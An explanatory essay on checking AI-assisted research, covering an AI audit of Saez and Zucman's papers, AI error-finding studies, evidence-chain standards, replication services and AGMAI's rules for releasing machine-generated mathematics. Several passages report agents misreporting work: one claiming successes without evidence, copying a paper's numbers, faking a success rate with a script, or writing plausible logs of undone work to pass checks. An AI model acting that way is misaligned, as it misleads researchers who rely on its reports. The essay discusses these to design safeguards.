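An automated check can spread like any other claim. One or more anonymous people used AI tools to audit 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their estimates of the income and wealth of the richest Americans. The economist Tyler Cowen shared the audit in the autumn of 2026, and Elon Musk then amplified Cowen's post on X.

On 3 November, Californians were due to vote on a one-time 5% tax on the state's roughly 200 billionaires, according to National Herald's *California vote on 3 November to tax the super-rich sparks demands* (2026). Saez had designed the proposal at the request of a large union, as Common Dreams' *'Are Readers Meant to Take This Seriously?'* reports, and Zucman had campaigned for it. Musk also had a stake in the wider argument. On 19 October, Zucman had publicly told him to pay more taxes, according to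 Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026).

According to Roger Pielke, a researcher who writes a newsletter on science and policy, the audit listed 147 serious problems but concluded that none was severe enough to overturn the core result of any paper. The audit classed 53 of the problems as major defects and 94 as major contested choices. The direction of the main results generally survives, but "headline magnitudes often do not". The auditors published the full audit online but did not release the code or data behind it. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it had appeared six days before the vote.

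Someone who read only one accurate post about the audit could get a poor idea of it, whether the post mentioned 147 serious problems or said that the main results generally survived. Effect sizes also matter. If a paper estimated that inequality had risen by ten percentage points and the true figure was three, the paper would be right about the direction, but the case for a new tax might look quite different.

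The audit's findings also need validation, because some of the 147 problems may be false alarms. If false alarms were as common as in the GPT-5 check by Bianchi and colleagues, about 25 would not be real problems. The actual number could be much higher or lower, and outsiders will find it harder to work out without the code and data. The 94 contested choices are even harder to judge, because competent analysts often disagree about methods.

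Even a correct count would be hard to interpret, since 147 problems in 138 papers is only about one per paper. To find out whether Saez and Zucman make more mistakes than other economists, the auditors would have to run the same tools on other economists' papers. Readers also can't tell whether the auditors examined several researchers and published only the most damaging results. People could easily treat the total as a score for the two men's credibility, the kind of misuse Lee warns about.

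The audit's timing limited what Saez and Zucman could do about it, although neither the timing nor the auditors' possible motives show that any of the defects is false. At one hour per defect, one person would need more than 18 working days to check all 147. An audit can therefore influence a public debate well before anyone has had time to validate it. Californians rejected the tax by 57% to 43%, according to *Tech billionaires spent more than $340m to defeat Prop 40* in Liberation Project, a newsletter that supported the tax. The result does not show whether the audit changed any votes.

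### Errors that the same tools bring to light

Pielke welcomes AI-assisted checking, though he argues that replications must also be replicable. He used Claude Code to repeat his own 1999 study, which linked hurricane damage in the United States to temperatures in the Pacific. The replication confirmed the original result, and the pattern also held in the 28 hurricane seasons since. Newer data and definitions changed how a few years were classified, and he had to judge whether that mattered. An author has an interest in confirming his own paper, but the study might otherwise never have been rechecked.

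The Hindustan Times article *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a check of economics papers that avoided some of the weaknesses of the Saez and Zucman audit. *The Economist* worked with Refine, a company that sells research verification. Refine randomly chose 100 papers that five leading journals had accepted in 2026, had several AI models review them, and had a person look over the serious errors. The models raised 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error, so the number of issues an AI tool flags is a poor guide to how unreliable a paper is. Because the sample was random, the result is also evidence about the journals as a whole, unlike an audit of two chosen authors.

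AI tools may now find planted errors more reliably than any of the reviewers described earlier. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports an experiment in which 15 models checked the medical manuscripts from the 2008 trial of human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers found 27%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error. But the best models did equally well on 58 clinical trials published in 2026, so familiarity with the old manuscripts probably doesn't explain the result. Models with high detection rates can still raise many false alarms, which someone has to sort out before the criticism spreads.

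AI tools can also help correct mistakes that people have copied for decades. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, noticed that a model's predictions of boiling points kept disagreeing with a standard reference database. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, he assumed the model was wrong until he went back to the original papers and found errors in the database, some of which came from inaccurate measurements made a century ago. A model that had learned the database's values would have repeated the errors, and Pios would have had no reason to check them.

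## Ways of organising validation

AI tools now find many errors, but what happens after an error is found depends on whether the authors kept records, whether anyone is responsible for checking and whether a failed check has consequences. Researchers and mathematicians have proposed several ways to organise validation. Most of these proposals respond to past failures, so one can ask whether they would have prevented those failures.

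### Records that link claims to evidence

Ding and colleagues offer a reporting checklist for research agents. Five of its eight items are disclosures they had already counted in existing systems, such as code, seeds and how developers selected results. The three new items require authors to state where their comparison methods came from and how much those methods were tuned, whether anything other than the system that made a claim also accepted it, and whether they registered their hypotheses before testing them.

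Each item comes with a minimum standard of evidence. A link to code counts only if it includes the software environment, scripts and data needed for a rerun. An execution trace has to contain the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a screenshot is not enough. If the agent in the lamp example had compared 40 measures, an honest checklist would have included that fact, but a dishonest or careless one might have left it out, and the reader would have to open the trace to find out.

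*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar requirement to each claim in a paper. Its standard, called chain of evidence, requires every claim to lead back through recorded steps to a source. *ScientistOne* distinguishes four types of claim, which the lamp paper can illustrate.

| Type of claim | In the lamp paper | Where the chain must end |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Earlier studies found faster growth under such lamps" | A real paper that supports the description |
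| Numerical | "12% taller" | The recorded output of the analysis |
| Methodological | "We left out seedlings that died" | The lines of code that do this |
| Conclusion | "The lamp makes seedlings taller" | The claims above, plus reasoning that a reader can check |

ScientistOne is a research agent that the team built at Google to meet this standard. It first writes a rough account in which every factual claim has a tag linking it to a log entry, a score file or a cited paper. A program confirms that the tagged items exist and that the scores match. A model then checks for problems the program can't detect, such as exaggerated conclusions, and the system removes or softens claims it can't support. The system checks every claim again after writing the full paper, because rewording can change a claim's meaning.

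The team also audited 75 papers, 15 from ScientistOne and 15 from each of four other systems. In the worst of the other systems, 21% of references did not exist, and reruns confirmed the reported score in only 42% of papers. ScientistOne had no invented references among 337, reruns confirmed its scores in all 12 papers where the audit reports a result, and its description of the method matched the code in 14 of 15. These results are good, but 12 passes out of 12 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and ScientistOne ought to do well because it was designed around the standard the audit applies. Two of the audit's four checks, including the comparison of method and code, are majority votes over repeated runs of language models, which reduces random errors but not mistakes a model makes every time.

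With a chain of evidence, someone could have found the script that added random noise to a preset success rate of 0.85, but only by comparing the described method with the code, because the reported number would have matched the log. No one could have found the heater beside the lamp this way, because no record of the run includes it.

Records can also help show who did what. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a minimum trace that includes every candidate result, each evaluator's verdict, the choices made between candidates and every point where a person steered the agent. If Anthropic had released such a trace for its enzyme search, outsiders could have seen how much its biologists guided the agents. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) cautions that a claim with a missing record can't be verified but may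 still be right. The system it describes keeps failed checks and repairs in the record, so readers can see if an agent replaced the code halfway through and the final score no longer bears on the original question.

All of this assumes that the records can be trusted. Ding and colleagues cite an attack that made untrusted material look trustworthy by passing it through an agent's own summary. A system therefore has to record the origin of a document when it arrives, before any agent rewrites it.

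### Acceptance in tiers

Gusev and Bernal Neira would let each field decide which kinds of result people may use after mechanical checks and agent review, and which still need a human reader. Fields would then require human reading for more or fewer kinds of result depending on what sample audits found. They note that institutions take years to change while models change within months, so a review policy written for today's models will take effect only after newer ones have replaced them. They want institutions to decide in advance how they will respond if, for example, agent review proves as reliable as expert review. A field might announce that it will stop reading routine calculations once an audit of 300 accepted ones finds no errors, and resume if a later audit finds three errors.

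Whether a person should read a result also depends on how much time an error would waste. Suppose 2% of accepted results are wrong, a human reader catches 80% of the wrong ones, and reading takes three days. Reading a result then has a 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% chance of catching an error, so it saves time on average only if an error would waste more than about 190 working days. An engineer who tests a bound before using it might lose a week if the bound is wrong. An error in a result that fifty later papers build on could easily waste more than 190 days, so the field might want a person to read that result even if agents are just as accurate on both kinds.

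The faulty certificate checker in the Purdue runs is a good test of this design. A field that accepted results after a mechanical check would have accepted 269 bounds, of which only 188 kept their certificates after the repair. About 30% of the certificates were unsound, so an audit of ten random ones would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of these. But none of the withdrawn bounds turned out to be false, so auditors would have had to inspect the certificates, not just check whether the bounds were true, to find the problem.

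When an audit finds serious problems, the field also has to revisit results it has already accepted. It can do this only if it has recorded which results passed under the old rule and which later work relies on them.

### Reviewers that fail separately

Ding and colleagues set a low minimum for independence, requiring only that the system or model that produces a claim not be the only one to accept it. This would have ruled out relying solely on the agent in Chen's experiment, which reported successes but left no evidence for them. It would still allow review by a closely related model, which may make many of the same mistakes. A stricter rule would require a reviewing model from another developer, though the correlations measured so far suggest that this alone helps only a little.

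Hiding the author's results until the reviewer has calculated its own may help more, because agents with access to a paper sometimes copied its numbers.

Another idea is to reward reviewers for finding faults, but a reviewer who earns something for every objection will raise a lot of bad ones. Suppose a confirmed fault earns one point and a false alarm costs c points. A reviewer who thinks an objection has a probability p of being right gains on average by raising it if:

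p > c / (1 + c)

A reviewer who gains one point for each correct objection and loses one for each wrong one should expect to gain points only from objections that are more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is cut to a quarter of a point, any objection with more than a 20% chance of being right is worth raising. A journal could use the lower penalty for a drug trial and the higher one for a routine paper. Somebody still has to decide which objections are right, unless the journal scores reviewers on errors it planted itself.

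Ding and colleagues describe a related method called debate, in which an agent argues against an adversarial copy of itself and a weaker judge decides between them. They report that debates can be gamed and that judges can become overconfident. The copy also has the same blind spots as the original, so neither side will raise flaws that fall within them. They also mention a proposal for a conference track for refutations and critiques, which would let human critics get a publication for showing that a result is wrong.

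### Standing replication services

Most reruns so far have been one-off studies. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose a permanent service that would check computational papers when authors submit them to a journal. One agent extracts the results from the paper, a second runs the authors' code, a third looks for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth tries reasonable alternative analyses. The service gives each part of the analysis a green badge for full agreement, amber for minor differences, or red for a blocking error or a gap in the evidence. Editors and authors see the badges before publication, and readers see them afterwards.

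The proposed pilot would cost 10 million dollars over three years, with 3 million a year from the US National Science Foundation and 1 million in computing credits. It would start with 50 journals and 2,500 papers in the first year and reach 15,000 papers by the third, at about 670 dollars per paper, including development. At that price, covering the roughly 3 million papers published each year would cost 2 billion dollars a year. The real figure should be lower, since development costs don't recur and many papers contain no computation. Brodeur and Barbarioli expect publishers' fees and donated computing to sustain the service later, but this is still optimistic.

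False alarms would be a serious problem. In the test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 got at least one answer wrong for 22% of papers, although people had already reproduced nearly all of the results. If a service made mistakes that often, more than a fifth of sound papers could get an undeserved amber or red badge. Newer agents may do much better, and editors could ask for a second run before acting on a red badge. But Brodeur and Barbarioli want US science agencies to require badges for grants from the third year, and a researcher could then lose her funding because of a false alarm. It would be safer to start by requiring only that authors respond to a red badge.

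A green badge would also have limits because the service, despite its name, would mostly reproduce results rather than replicate them. The lamp paper would probably get a green badge for its 12%. *LLM-Assisted Replication as Scientific Infrastructure* makes a more modest case for the same kind of tool. It describes attempts to reproduce well-known papers, some of which failed because the papers left out details of their methods, and concludes that automated checks can locate discrepancies but cannot decide what is true. It proposes using them before submission, at the journal, after publication and on old studies.

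### Rules for releasing results

The most detailed rules for releasing machine-generated findings come from mathematics. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) began when OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group of nine, who are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, in September 2026, after more than 600 mathematicians and others had replied to a survey. The recommendations differ depending on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands it, she should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks as usual. If nobody fully understands it, the company should release it with enough information for others to study it, and pay for some of that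 work. The table compares the main technical recommendations with OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts a week later.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository; said it was considering community-hosted options |
| Record later changes | Keeps earlier versions public |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
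| Publish summaries of the reasoning | Did so for ten of 372 families of results |
| State the time and cost | Gave computing estimates, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average |
| Formalise proofs where possible | Did so for about 42% of the main results |
| Say how many similar problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | Said it had posed about 4,000 problems; outsiders still don't know who chose some of them |

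International Business Times reports that OpenAI had consulted AGMAI, which has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI did not follow the first recommendation in AGMAI's document, that companies not test advanced problems on models other researchers can't use.

The versioning rule was first tested within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that corrections appear as new versions, and Infobae reports that each withdrawn manuscript now carries a note explaining the gap. Two of the three were withdrawn only because they depended on the other, so recording dependencies mattered as much as the correction. But readers who had already downloaded a manuscript would not see the note. AGMAI wants every paper to have a permanent identifier, which would at least let search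 tools and agents look up its current status.

AGMAI also recommends publishing data that link each part of a written proof to its formal counterpart. This might have prevented the confusion over the Navier–Stokes proof, in which the paper used a bound of m + 4 and the Lean code used m + 5. Anyone compiling the links would have had to match the two bounds and would have noticed the difference.

AGMAI asks for the number of failures, while Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The full list would show whether the model failed mostly in certain areas, where its apparent successes might also deserve more suspicion. A company could also ask the model to prove statements known to be false. Counting how often it produces a supposed proof would give a rough idea of how often it produces convincing false proofs.

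The recommendations favour releasing significant results as soon as possible, with clear labels, over long private checks. If formalising a proof would take too long, the company should state how far the formalisation has got. OpenAI's decision to withhold its Yang–Mills proof while five physicists examine it goes against this. Private checking protects readers from many errors, but it leaves a committee chosen for one result to do work that a whole field could share.

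### Authorship, disclosure and responsibility

According to AGMAI, authors in mathematics should understand a paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A group of 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 adapted this norm to large projects. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests naming who did what, as laboratory scientists often do, with validation as one of the roles. If the roles are unclear, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. Neither formal proof nor AI checking replaces this understanding and responsibility.

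Under this rule, the two Purdue researchers could not yet publish most of their agents' 45 potential papers, because they haven't read enough of them. Publication would be no faster than people can read, so correct results might go unused. But the Harvard group also supports separate repositories for AI-generated results. A finding could be kept there, labelled as not vouched for by anyone, until someone understands it well enough to write a paper.

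The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Disclosure rules are hard to enforce. ICML 2026 banned some of its reviewers from using language models, and 22.5% of those reviewers later said they had used one anyway. A requirement that authors submit their code and logs is easier to enforce because an editor can check whether the files are there.

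Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author, also used AI reviewers, so it tested machine authorship and machine review together. Of the 27 accepted papers that FabScore checked, 16 had at least one mismatch with their code, and the AI reviewers had missed most of the mismatches. Naming an AI system as the author made the papers' origin clear but did not help catch the errors. Rerunning the code before acceptance could have caught many of them, but authors would first have had to supply the missing code or evidence for most of their claims.

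### A plan for 700 results

Suppose a company releases 700 mathematical results, of which 294 have formal proofs and 406 do not. These numbers are close to those of OpenAI's October release. The table uses assumed working times of two hours to compare a formal statement with a claim and three days to check a paper.

| Step | Who does it | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of results and publish it, with prompts and dependencies | The company | |
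| Rerun Lean on the 294 formal proofs and list their axioms | An independent group | A few |
| Compare the 294 formal statements with the claims in the papers | Mathematicians in each field | 74 |
| Draw 60 of the other 406 results at random | A mathematical society | |
| Check those 60 in full | Specialists with no ties to the company | 180 |
| Publish the verdicts and label all 700 results | An independent repository | |

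The plan takes roughly 260 working days, compared with almost 1,300 for checking all 406 informal proofs as well as the formal statements. The society could tie its random draw to a public lottery held after the company has fixed the list, so that nobody can know in advance which papers the specialists will read. It should also define a serious error beforehand, for example as one that leaves the main theorem unproved.

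If the 60 sampled papers contain no serious error, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on the error rate. Because the batch has only 406 results, the exact bound is 4.4%, or 18 wrong results. One error in the sample would raise the bound to about 7%, or 29 wrong results. The specialists would then read everything connected with the faulty paper, followed by another random sample. If that sample also contained an error, they would read all 406.

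This rule is strict. If 20 of the 406 results were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only four were wrong, it would still include at least one 47% of the time and trigger more reading. A field that could tolerate a 1% error rate might prefer a larger first sample and allow one error in it.

Even a clean audit would not make each unread result safe to build on. At an error rate of 4.4%, a proof that depends on five unread results would have a 20% chance of relying on at least one that is wrong, if the errors are independent. The repository should therefore label each result as formally proved with a matching statement, read by a specialist, or unread but from an audited batch. Anyone who needs an unread result for something important should read it or pay someone to do so.

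The plan would give false confidence if the specialists missed many errors. If they caught only half, the bound after a clean sample would rise to almost 10%. The society could measure how many they miss by adding a few papers with planted errors to the pile. It could similarly test the people comparing formal statements, for example by swapping the bounds in ten of the statements.

A second danger is that the company may have tried to formalise some of the 406 results and failed, perhaps because the proofs were wrong. Those results deserve more attention than ones it never tried to formalise, so the company should disclose every attempt, and the society could then sample the failed ones more heavily. The audit would also be invalid if the company replaced papers after the sample was drawn, or if specialists declined difficult papers and someone substituted easier ones.

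Even for the 294 results with formal proofs, anyone who wants to reuse a step from a paper still has to check that step, because the Lean proof may differ from the paper's proof. The plan also doesn't establish that any of the 700 results is new.

### Objections and replies

Checking on this scale takes a lot of time and money, and most of the work falls on people who didn't produce the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Most of the others apparently still had at least three quarters of their saved time left, and some of it could go to further checking. AGMAI says the company behind a large release should pay for checking through existing nonprofit institutions that decide how to spend the money, so that the company can't choose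 its own checkers. The Harvard group wants universities to give credit for work such as turning a verified machine proof into readable mathematics, though it admits that the transition may increase the burden on faculty. Brodeur and Barbarioli would save money by using volunteer graduate students for quality control, but this is a poor substitute for paid work because it hides part of the service's cost and gives a critical job to people with little power to contradict a senior author.

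Authors and agents could also learn to satisfy a checklist without doing what it asks. An agent that can write a paper can also write a plausible log of work it didn't do, and one that gets many attempts at a fixed set of checks may find their weak points. Rerunning a random sample of submissions on the checker's own computers would make this harder, particularly if authors don't know which claims the checker will test. A script could still pass by returning the same invented number every time it runs.

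Unequal access to computing is harder to fix. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, in The Indian Express, reports AGMAI's warning that companies' private models could create a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else. Checking a finished proof in Lean takes far less computing than finding it, so the gap matters less for validation than for discovery. A public replication service could also help researchers who can't afford many reruns. But neither Lean nor such a service would let outsiders repeat an unreleased model's search for a proof, so they couldn't find out how often the model succeeds or how much help it had.

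Finally, people may sign papers and reviews they haven't read, especially if every finding needs a signature. A signature is more informative if the signer has to state what she checked, for example "I compared the formal statement with Theorem 1 but did not read the proof". AGMAI's traditional route also requires the author to give talks and answer questions from other mathematicians, which is a harder test. Journals could test reviewers by occasionally sending them a paper with a planted error, and stop counting the approvals of those who repeatedly miss errors that most other reviewers find.
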